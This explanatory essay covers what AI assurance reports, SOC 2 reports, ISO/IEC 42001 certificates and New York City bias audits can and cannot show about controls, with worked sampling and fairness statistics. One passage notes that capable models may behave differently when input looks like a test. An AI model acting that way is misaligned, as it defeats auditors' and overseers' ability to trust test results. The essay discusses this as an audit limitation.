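# Do AI assurance reports show that controls work?

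## What an assurance report claims about a control

In an assurance report, an outside party states its conclusion about a subject after measuring it against stated criteria. The best-known report of this kind is the auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. Accountants have since extended the method to sustainability figures, compliance with laws and value for money. Companies and public bodies have recently begun to buy similar reports on machine-learning systems, which are software that derives its rules from past examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Some buy them to reassure customers, and others because the law requires it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists audit or assessment duties in European, Canadian, Californian and New York City rules.

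An assurance report is often about a control, which is a rule, process or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a specified failure. The organisation that runs the control is the auditee. Readers mostly want to know whether the control works, but "works" has several meanings. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists designing, implementing and operating controls as three separate tasks for managers in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). A manager could do all three competently and still not know what happened to the people the control was meant to protect.

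### One control, four questions

Suppose a software vendor sells employers a model that scores job applicants and recommends some of them for interview. The vendor releases a new version every two weeks, or 26 a year. Before each release, a data scientist must run the new version on a file of past applications and calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the model recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the vendor's rule, any ratio below 0.8 blocks the release.

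An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether the check is documented, by reading the release policy. That is useful to know, but the policy alone doesn't show whether anyone follows it.

To judge whether the design is sound, the auditor asks whether the check would catch biased releases if staff ran it exactly as written. It might miss them if the past applications come from banking while the vendor's newest customers run warehouses. It might also miss bias that arises after the scoring. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) imagine a hiring tool that spreads candidates over several pages, so that recruiters contact those on the first page far more often than the rest. The model could then recommend men and women at equal rates while recruiters interviewed them at very unequal rates, and a ratio computed from the recommendations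 would be falsely reassuring.

Even if the design of the check is excellent, the vendor may have released some urgent fixes without running it. To determine whether the check operated all year, the auditor needs evidence from across the year that a competent person ran it before each release and that the vendor did not release versions that failed.

A perfect operating record does not show that the check reduced bias. If all 26 versions passed, the prospect of the check may have made the developers careful, or every version may have been going to pass anyway. If women's interview rate rose during the year, an employer's new job advertisements may have been the cause. To show that the check reduced bias, somebody has to measure what happened to real applicants and compare it with a defensible estimate of what would have happened without the check.

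Auditors call the second question design effectiveness, which is whether a control would achieve its aim if it ran as described. They call the third operating effectiveness, which is whether the control ran as designed, consistently, over a stated period. The fourth question concerns the outcome, and the accounting standards have no equally settled term for it.

### Which report answers which question

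The international standard for reports on a supplier's controls is ISAE 3402, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants publishes as *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). It provides for two kinds of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor concludes that, as of one specified date, the supplier's description of its system is fair and the design of its controls is suitable. The auditor must also observe and inspect enough to establish that the supplier has put the controls in place, but for the hiring vendor, a single release check on that date could be enough. A Type 2 report covers a period and adds a conclusion on whether the controls operated effectively, along with a description of the auditor's tests and their results. Good results from last year do not justify less testing this year.

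A Type 2 report may also cover the outcome, depending on how the control objectives are worded, and the auditee largely controls that wording. Under ISAE 3402, controls operate effectively when they give reasonable assurance that the supplier met its "control objectives", which the supplier writes unless a law or an outside body has specified them. The vendor might write "every release undergoes a bias check before deployment". Running the check meets that objective, whatever happens to the applicants. It might instead write "no released version recommends any group at less than 0.8 times the top group's rate", which is much closer to an outcome. The auditor has to find the objectives reasonable in the circumstances, and both of these probably are. So a reader of a Type 2 report should check the objective before reading the auditor's opinion.

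A reader should also look for what the description leaves out. If the vendor builds its product on another company's language model, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text allows a "carve-out", in which the auditor does not test that company's controls. The vendor may also assume that employers will do their part, such as leaving the cut-off score alone. If the description says the controls depend on this, the auditor must state that the audit did not evaluate the employers' part.

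ISAE 3402 covers only services that bear on customers' financial reporting. An auditor of the bias check would work under a broader standard, ISAE 3000, and borrow the two-type structure from ISAE 3402. SOC 2, a US report format common among technology vendors, also separates Type 1 from Type 2.

A certificate, by contrast, is a statement by an accredited body that an organisation meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI. It covers the organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and internal reviews. A certificate gives some reason to believe that the vendor has a working process for handling bias risks, but it does not show whether the check ran before the second release in July.

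The last kind of report contains no conclusion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also wrote ISAE 3402, covers such reports in *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020). The client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results. For the hiring vendor, a finding might be: "The release log lists 26 releases. We found a dated test file for 24 of them." Readers decide for themselves whether the two missing files matter. The practitioner must turn down procedures that plainly do not fit the purpose of the work, but otherwise the client's choice of procedures determines what readers can learn from the report.

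In the table below, "yes" means that a report of that kind addresses the question, whether or not the answer flatters the auditee.

| Kind of report | Is the check documented? | Is the design sound? | Did it operate all year? | Did it reduce bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Yes, at one date | Yes, at one date | No | No |
| Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the tests and results | Only if the control objective is itself an outcome |
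| Certificate | Yes, for the management system | In part | In part, with no conclusion on this check over a stated period | No |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Facts only | No opinion | Facts only, for the procedures on the list | No opinion; facts if a procedure measures it |

### Criteria, evidence, level of assurance and independence

ISAE 3000, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), is the general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. An assurance engagement under it involves at least three parties: someone responsible for the subject, a practitioner who examines it, and users who want to rely on the result. The practitioner may accept the work as an assurance engagement only if certain preconditions are met. The most important precondition for AI is that suitable criteria exist.

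Criteria are the benchmarks the auditor uses to judge the subject. Suitable criteria are relevant to the users' decisions, complete enough to include anything that would change those decisions, reliable enough that different practitioners would reach similar results, neutral, and understandable. The board excludes vague descriptions of expectations, so "the model treats applicants fairly" fails as a criterion, while "each group's impact ratio, computed on all applications from the past twelve months, is at least 0.8" could pass. Two sets of criteria can both be suitable and still give different answers. In the board's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting the complaints a company has resolved, and another by counting repeat purchases within three months. Criteria that come from a law or a recognised expert body are presumed suitable.

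The practitioner then needs enough evidence of good enough quality. With AI systems, either the auditor or the auditee can produce it. Lam and colleagues call it direct assessment when the auditor tests the model, and indirect verification when the auditee runs the tests and the auditor judges the quality of that work. They built their own framework on indirect verification. They argue that it scales better and that an auditor who runs the tests is poorly placed to judge them impartially, but they concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. They all work for a firm that sells such audits. Cen and Alur argue instead that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs of their own choosing and record what comes back. They also grant that black-box tests cannot establish whether a developer follows good practice. An auditor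 with only query access could learn a lot about how the hiring model treats applicants but could not tell whether the vendor ran its check in July.

How much work the auditor does with this evidence depends on the level of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and its conclusion takes a positive form, stating that in the auditor's opinion the controls operated effectively in all material respects. Limited assurance rests on less work, typically more questions to staff and less testing of controls. Its conclusion takes a negative form, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest otherwise. This is a much weaker claim, though a careless reader could miss the difference. Limited assurance also spans a wide range, which the IAASB describes as running from just above a "more than inconsequential" gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The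 board adds that auditors ordinarily cannot quantify the level. An auditor who finds material problems may give a qualified conclusion ("except for two releases in August"), give an adverse one, or decline to give one.

An assurance conclusion is worth more than the auditee's own word because the auditor is independent. Under the accountants' code of ethics, auditors should be independent both in mind and in appearance, and threats to independence include large or contingent fees, long acquaintance, and reviewing one's own earlier work. The auditee still normally pays the auditor. Accounting firms work under regulators and liability rules that took a very long time to build, but in AI auditing, Lam and colleagues report, little or nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass in order to win clients, or auditees from shopping around for a lenient auditor. This claim deserves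 some weight because, given where they work, it is an admission against their own interest.

### Inquiry, observation, inspection, re-performance

Auditors collect evidence about controls in a few ways, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, defines in *AS 1105*. The standard is for financial audits, but its categories are easy to apply to AI assurance.

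In an inquiry, the auditor asks the data scientist whether the bias check runs before each release and judges whether the answer is coherent. Under the standard, inquiry of company staff alone is never enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective. Observation means watching somebody run the check. It gives good evidence about that one occasion, but the board warns that people may do the job differently because an auditor is in the room. Inspection means examining records, here the dated test files and sign-offs. Their value as evidence depends on where they came from and how easily someone could have produced them afterwards.

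Re-performance is the most demanding of the four. The auditor independently runs the check on the stored model version and test file, then compares the ratios with those on record. Lam and colleagues suggest a different procedure for verifying evidence, in which the auditor watches the auditee repeat the computation in an interview. In the PCAOB's terms, that is observation, and it has the same weaknesses. Re-performance is also limited, because an auditor who repeats a badly designed check on the same unrepresentative file will get the same reassuring ratios.

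All of this assumes the auditor has a complete list. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company supplies, and for the hiring vendor this rule most obviously applies to the release log. If a Friday-night fix was never logged, it can't be sampled, and the auditor could re-perform every check on the list without learning of it.

### What a clean sample supports

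Auditors seldom examine every item. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a population to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Under an earlier wording of the PCAOB's rule on sample size, auditors testing a control were to consider the failure rate they could tolerate, the rate they expected, and the risk they would accept of relying on the control too much.

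If a control fails at a true rate *p* and the auditor draws *n* items at random from a large population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 5% and *n* = 59, that chance is 0.95^59, or about 4.85%. So if the true failure rate were 5% or higher, a sample of 59 would show no failures less than 5% of the time, and an auditor who finds none can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. The sample needs at least 59 items because with 58 the chance is slightly above 5%. If the auditor finds one failure, supporting the same statement takes a sample of 93 items with no second failure.

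This is a weaker result than it may sound. A control that fails one time in a hundred will produce a clean sample of 59 more than half the time (0.99^59 ≈ 0.55). And the required sample grows in proportion as the tolerable rate shrinks. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

so ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, every one of them clean.

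The relevant figure depends on what counts as an item. The hiring vendor has only 26 releases, so the auditor can examine them all, with no sampling error. But the model also makes decisions about individual applicants, perhaps two million a year. Suppose the failure is rejecting a qualified applicant because of a foreign-sounding name. A rate of 5% would mean 100,000 such rejections a year, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 200. A clean record on 26 releases and a clean sample of 59 applicants are both respectable audit evidence, but neither comes close to ruling out harm on that scale.

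An audit's result also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until evidence overturns it, to a legal presumption. The 59-item test starts from the presumption that the control fails too often, and the auditee needs a clean sample to overturn it. An auditor could equally presume that the model treats men and women alike and look for a statistically significant difference. A small sample then favours the auditee. If the model recommends 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the vendor's own threshold, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate but would provide almost no evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

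### Assumptions that machine learning strains

The sampling formula depends on random draws. Releases are easy to sample at random because a list of them exists. There is no list of the model's future inputs, because next year's applicants have not applied yet, so testers use old applications or write artificial ones. The PCAOB does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items to a whole population, and much model testing uses hand-picked inputs. The formula also requires independent trials, which testers do not always have. A tester might reach 30,000 trials by taking 100 CVs and making 300 variants of each with different names and addresses. If the model's errors depend mainly on the underlying CV, the test is closer to 100 trials than to 30,000, and a result with no failures supports a failure rate below about 3%, not below 1 in 10,000.

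The formula also assumes that the system being tested stays the same. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text requires the description behind a Type 2 report to include relevant changes to the system during the period, but it does not require the auditor to test after the report's date. That suits a payroll process that changes once every few years, but the hiring vendor replaces its model every fortnight. If 30 of the 59 clean trials came from one version and 29 from its successor, the evidence on the successor alone supports only a failure rate below about 10%, and there is no direct evidence on the version that ships the week after the report. One can fairly defend a conclusion about operating effectiveness on the grounds that the control, the check itself, has stayed the same, but this gives little support to a conclusion about outcomes.

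Agreement on criteria is harder to reach than in accounting. Lam and colleagues note that experts still disagree over mathematical definitions of fairness, and a small example shows that more data would not resolve this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the model recommends exactly the qualified applicants. The model has made no mistakes, but its impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6, so the vendor's check would block it. To pass, the model would have to turn away qualified men or recommend unqualified women. Someone who distrusts the measure of "qualified", perhaps because it reflects past discrimination, may well think the check should block the model. An auditor has no professional technique for deciding between these positions and can only apply the criterion the engagement specifies.

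Finally, auditors assume that testing barely changes the subject, except that employees may take more care when observed. Developers who see the same test file 26 times a year will learn, deliberately or not, to build models that do well on that file, and its ratios can improve even if results for live applicants do not. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that companies could reverse-engineer their audit criteria in a similar way, though they do not expect it soon. The most capable general-purpose models may themselves behave differently when their input looks like a test. In that case, even 30,000 trials without a failure limit the failure rate only under test conditions, and the auditor needs a separate reason to think the model behaves the same way in use.

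## SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI products

Companies that buy AI products can rarely examine the model, so they usually ask the vendor for documents, often a SOC 2 report or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A vendor can hold both documents even while its model's performance steadily declines.

### What each document attests

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, designed SOC 2 for companies that handle other companies' data. A licensed, independent accountant assesses the company's controls over its information systems against the AICPA's trust services criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The five categories of criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the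 company decides whether to add the others. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, matters most for an AI product, but the company can leave it out.

The SOC 2 criteria are general, and the company picks the controls to meet them. One criterion requires the company to monitor its systems for anomalies, and another requires it to test and approve changes before they go live. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the company's controls provided reasonable assurance that it met its own service commitments, which are its promises to customers. The company therefore has a large say in what counts as success, as it does with the control objectives in ISAE 3402.

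According to Roval's *SOC 2 for AI agents*, a vendor's guide, the current criteria do not mention AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. The AICPA last revised the criteria in 2022. It is taking comments on a new draft until 15 January 2027, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, and has also published a separate draft on how companies should describe their systems. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, expects the new criteria to cover AI, but for now auditors have to interpret the current ones broadly to cover it.

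ISO/IEC 42001 has a broader scope and deals less directly with the model. Accounting Today's *KPMG hails ISO 42001 certification* describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls, and check through internal audits and management reviews that the arrangements work. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation may exclude some if it explains why. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate.

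ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. National accreditation bodies can hold certifiers to these requirements, which should make it harder for a firm with no AI expertise to issue certificates. But even an auditor who understands machine learning very well still judges only the management system.

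A customer can also learn more from a Type 2 SOC 2 report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The report covers a period rather than a single date, and in it the auditor lists the tests and the exceptions found. The certificate is usually a page or two with the organisation's name, the scope and the dates. It doesn't include any minor problems the certifier found.

### Evidence for a drift monitor

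Suppose the hiring vendor from the previous section wants a control against drift, which is a change in a model's performance as live data move away from the data it learned from. Applicants might start writing their CVs with chatbots, for instance. Every Monday a program compares the past week's scores with those from a reference period, using a common measure called the population stability index. It sorts the scores into bands and calculates

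PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the share of applicants in band *i* during the reference period and *a*ᵢ is the share last week. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. If the low, middle and high bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants in the reference period and 40%, 30% and 30% last week, the index is about 0.022 + 0 + 0.041, or 0.063. The vendor has set its alarm at 0.1, a common rule of thumb, so nothing happens. When the alarm does go off, a data scientist must investigate within five working days and record what they decided.

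For a Type 2 report, the auditor would want the written procedure, the history of changes to the threshold, proof that the program ran in all 52 weeks, and the record of every alarm. If there were nine alarms, the auditor could inspect all nine and use stored scores to recalculate the index for some of the weeks without alarms. If no one responded to two of the alarms for a month, the auditor would report them as exceptions.

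An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier would spend less time on individual weeks. It would look for evidence that the vendor's risk assessment covers drift, that a named person is responsible for monitoring, that the vendor had a reason for choosing this index and this threshold, and that managers discussed the results and acted on them. It would probably also look at a few Monday results as examples of the system at work.

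The monitor could miss an important failure even if all this evidence is in order. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each week. In the reference week, the model recommends 40 of each. Six months later, it recommends 50 men and 30 women. If the vendor uses two bands, recommended and not recommended, 80 of the 200 applicants fall in the first band both times, so the index is exactly zero even though the impact ratio for women has dropped from 1 to 0.6. The program ran every Monday and raised no alarm, so the auditor can truthfully report no exceptions.

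A SOC 2 auditor judges the design of this monitor against the vendor's commitments. If the vendor never promised its customers anything about equal treatment, even a careful auditor would have little basis for objecting to the design. The ISO certifier has somewhat more basis to object because the standard calls for organisations to consider effects on people, though the vendor still decides how to measure those effects.

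The audit firm Linford & Co wrote in April 2026 that auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI", only on the controls around it, according to State of AI, an anonymous reference site. This seems slightly too strong, because a vendor could promise its customers an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in every release, and an auditor could then test the controls over that promise. However, few vendors seem likely to make such a promise voluntarily.

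Other firms sell a separate product for this purpose. In *AI Accuracy*, Sensiba advertises agreed-upon procedures that include tests of accuracy and bias, and tells prospective clients that the work can shorten sales cycles and lower legal liability. Such a report would give customers facts about the model but no conclusion, which is still more than most SOC 2 reports offer.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

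The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that five accounting and finance associations fund, wrote the internal control framework that much of corporate America uses. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the framework's 17 principles to models that produce text, images and code, and advises companies on which controls to build. The trust services criteria follow the same principles, so COSO's recommendations tend to reach SOC 2 audits eventually.

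COSO's guidance sorts uses of generative AI into eight types by what the system does, from extracting data to making forecasts and carrying out whole workflows, and gives minimum controls and sample metrics for each. Because these models are probabilistic and can produce wrong answers that sound confident, COSO says staff should treat an output as a claim that needs checking. It also wants companies to put prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources under the same change control as any other important setting, and to give each tool a named owner.

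COSO's most relevant advice on drift is to monitor continuously or close to it, because models, prompts and source data change so often. Checking only when the vendor releases an update would not be enough if the hiring product ran on another company's language model. That company could update its model between the vendor's releases and change the scores without any change to the vendor's code. COSO lists this lack of visibility into suppliers' updates among the main risks.

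The suggestion that generative AI can help govern generative AI is more questionable. One example is cross-checking an output against several independent models. If two models each make errors on 5% of cases, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. If they learned from similar text and share the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 5%, and people would be trusting their agreement for no good reason. A company that relies on this control needs to measure how often the models fail together.

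COSO's guidance advises managers on how to run controls. COSO says its control mappings close the gap between governance frameworks and audit requirements. They may well do so, and companies that follow the guidance should have better records for an auditor to inspect. But nobody issues certificates against the guidance or reports on whether the controls improved results.

### Testing the agent itself

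In October 2026 the AICPA moved closer to testing AI behaviour directly by partnering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines SOC 2 with technical tests of the agents. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, describes it as a pilot and expects a full launch in early 2027, so it has no track record yet.

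AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, has a standard called AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) described the company's goal as building insurance, audit and certification for AI agents. The audit firm Schellman, which works with AIUC, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence about the controls of the company being certified. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a schedule of quarterly red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls.

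This is stronger evidence than a SOC 2 report alone, because someone outside the company is trying to make the product fail. How much it shows depends on the tests. KPMG, which has had one of its own agents certified, describes the process as independent adversarial testing. If an agent passed 900 tests drawn at random from everyday use, the formula from the previous section would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 300. That limit doesn't apply to 900 adversarial tests, because they aren't a random sample. Most users are less hostile than a red team, which suggests a lower failure rate in practice, but a determined attacker may know a trick that the testers didn't think of.

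Quarterly testing helps only partly with products that change quickly. The hiring vendor ships 26 versions a year, and four rounds of tests could cover at most four of them. Retesting could also miss drift altogether if the applicants change but the model doesn't, because a fixed set of scenarios will produce much the same results every quarter. The testers would need to update the scenarios with recent live data to detect this drift.

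AIUC's position is unusual because it wrote the standard, runs the tests, approves the auditors and sells insurance on the agents. The insurance could give AIUC a reason to test strictly, since an insurer that passes bad agents will have to pay claims on them. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC transfers to other insurers.

### Certified on paper

Researchers have studied for decades how closely certified firms follow standards in practice, mostly using two older standards, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management. In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), Christmann and Taylor examined firms in China that all held ISO 9000 certificates, from the same family as ISO 9001. The firms differed in how thoroughly they followed the standard day to day, so the certificate alone did not show how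 closely a firm followed it. Firms followed the standard more closely when customers cared about it, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses.

Other studies suggest that certificates carry some information on average. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 in California. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

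These comparisons are hard to interpret because well-run firms may be more likely to seek certificates, and matching removes only the differences researchers can measure. Firms could also improve on average even if a sizeable minority adopted the standard only on paper. The finding about customers seems the most useful for AI. A buyer who asks only whether the vendor has a certificate gives the vendor little reason to do more than obtain one.

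### The allegations against Delve

Auditors have also been accused of a much cruder failure, doing no real testing at all. An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for collecting compliance evidence, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the information security standard, and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats these claims as unproven and warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability.

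The accusers, who call themselves DeepDelver, posted what they say are leaked reports and a leaked spreadsheet. In *Delve*, DeepDelver also alleges that the start-up hosted public trust pages listing security measures nobody had put in place. According to wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which takes the accusers' side, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo. Delve's chief executive responded that the source was a hacker, not a whistleblower. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether anybody tested the controls.

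Wemoral adds that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither is a finding, because an investor may drop a company simply to protect its reputation, and a lawsuit begins with one side's claims.

The near-identical reports are suggestive but prove less than they seem to, because auditors use templates and small software companies that run on the same cloud service may honestly have very similar controls. A shared typing error is evidence of a shared template. Matching test results would be far more damaging, because hundreds of companies would not all have had the same staff changes, incidents and missed reviews. The auditors' working papers could settle the question, since they should record which items the auditor picked at each company, when, and with what findings.

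The speed that Delve reportedly promised raises a similar doubt. Wemoral says that the normal process takes six to twelve months and that Delve offered the same result in days. Software can gather records quickly, and an auditor could plausibly report on the design of controls at a single date within a short time. But to conclude that a control operated for six months, the auditor needs six months of records, and software cannot supply them if the company switched the control on last week.

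Concerns about this part of the market went beyond one company. The Journal of Accountancy reported warnings from accountants that the push for high-volume SOC work could reduce quality and objectivity. CertPro, a compliance vendor, says the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews of SOC 2 work from 1 June 2026. In a peer review, one accounting firm checks another's engagements. Expanding this oversight is a sensible remedy because a reviewer can ask for the working papers that customers never see.

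### What the profession says in its defence

Accountants can fairly reply that many critics fault SOC 2 for not doing things it was never meant to do. The summary of an April 2026 episode of AICPA & CIMA's *Journal of Accountancy Podcast* describes a SOC report as independent assurance that controls are suitably designed and operating effectively, and stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The report sets out its scope, its period and any exceptions. Reasonable assurance has always meant high confidence, not a guarantee. Similarly, a KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the firm's AIUC-1 certificate is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk.

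The limited scope of a SOC 2 report is a good defense when a customer buys a biased hiring tool and blames the auditor, because the customer could have read in the report that nobody promised to test for bias. It is not a defense against the kind of allegation made against Delve. If an auditor describes a test that never took place, the statement is false whatever the report's scope, and a lower level of assurance would not excuse it.

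The defence also depends on people reading the reports. Vendors commonly show customers a badge on a website and provide the full report only on request, under a confidentiality agreement. The AICPA may have added to the confusion by insisting that SOC 2 is not a certification and then lending its name to an "assurance certification" for AI agents.

### Assessing process and outcomes together

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing methods assess both how an organisation made its AI system and the results, and that guidance such as ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps organisations govern themselves. Their framework aims to assess both. It starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring. The assessor then interviews leaders, developers,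 users and affected communities, and scores the system against a rubric of good practice. The final report includes recommendations for improvement.

Such an assessor would have a better chance than a SOC 2 auditor of catching the hiring vendor's faulty drift monitor. Recruiters might tell the assessor that they were seeing fewer women, and the assessor would look at the model's results as well as the Monday log. However, Kim and colleagues use "outcomes" fairly narrowly, with evidence drawn from data, models and experimental results. A test of the model's impact ratio would count, but it would not show who eventually got the job. They also say that they do not try to establish whether better processes cause better outcomes. They take that link as a widely accepted premise, but a sceptic about certificates would dispute it.

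Kim and colleagues also use "assurance" differently from accountants. They contrast it with auditing, which they see as more punitive and backward-looking, and want the assessor to work with the organisation throughout the system's life. This could get problems fixed sooner, but assessors could also end up judging changes they had recommended themselves.

Kim and colleagues tested the framework on two systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool that a government agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Using the framework, they found problems specific to each system, and they judged it usable in two very different organisations. But they ran both pilots of a framework they had designed themselves, and the experts assessed how useful it seemed without trying it on a system of their own.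 They call this early evidence and ask for larger and longer studies. One helpful study would give several outside assessors the same system, with faults that the researchers already knew about, and count how many each assessor found.

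## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish an independent auditor's figures on how often their hiring tools select people of each sex and race. It does not require anyone to examine what the vendor or the employer does to keep the tool fair, whereas SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates mainly cover an organisation's processes. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

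### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

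Suppose the hiring vendor from the earlier sections sells its model to two employers. One ranks applicants by the score alone, and the other treats the score as one of five equally weighted factors. The law covers the first employer but not the second, although both use the same model. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

An employer that uses a covered tool needs a bias audit no more than a year old. The employer hires the auditor, who can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and it must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day.

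The law sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit therefore resembles the agreed-upon procedures described earlier, which give readers facts but no conclusion. The main difference is that the city chose the procedures, so the client can't leave out those that might produce unfavorable results.

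### The impact ratio and its margin of error

If the vendor's model selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The usual benchmark in US employment practice is 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. Enforcement agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, according to federal guidelines quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination, so a tool may be lawful at 0.75 or unlawful at 0.85.

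The ratio is also only an estimate. If a tool selects *a* of *m* women and *b* of *n* men, an approximate 95% interval for the underlying ratio is

(*a*/*m*) / (*b*/*n*) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*))

For the 2,000 applicants above, the interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.91. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the underlying ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

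For a small employer, the impact ratio is very imprecise. Suppose the tool selects 10 of 40 men and 8 of 40 women. The ratio is 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule, but the interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.8. The data are compatible with a tool that selects women at about a third of the men's rate and with one that strongly favours women. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and selecting one fewer would have lowered it to 0.70. At these selection rates, estimating the ratio to within a tenth of its value would take about 3,000 applicants of each sex.

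The rule doesn't require auditors to publish a confidence interval for an impact ratio, and one of its worked examples shows why they should. In it, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the results are broken down by 14 combinations of sex and race, two of which have only four members. Two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above the median, their ratio would have been 1.00.

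Comparing every group with whichever group did best can also exaggerate the differences between them, because among many groups, one will probably do unusually well by luck and another unusually badly. In *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show that if six groups have the same true average, the expected gap between the highest and lowest results is about 2.25 times the expected gap between two such groups. They had missed this in an earlier draft, where they treated a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

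For 14 equal groups, the multiple is about three. If an unbiased tool selected a quarter of all applicants, and each of the 14 groups had 40 members, the lowest impact ratio would typically be around 0.4. A reader who didn't know this would probably think the tool was badly biased.

### Tools that give scores

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the rule in effect assumes that every employer selects half of the applicants. The auditor finds the median score for the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it (the "scoring rate"), and divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

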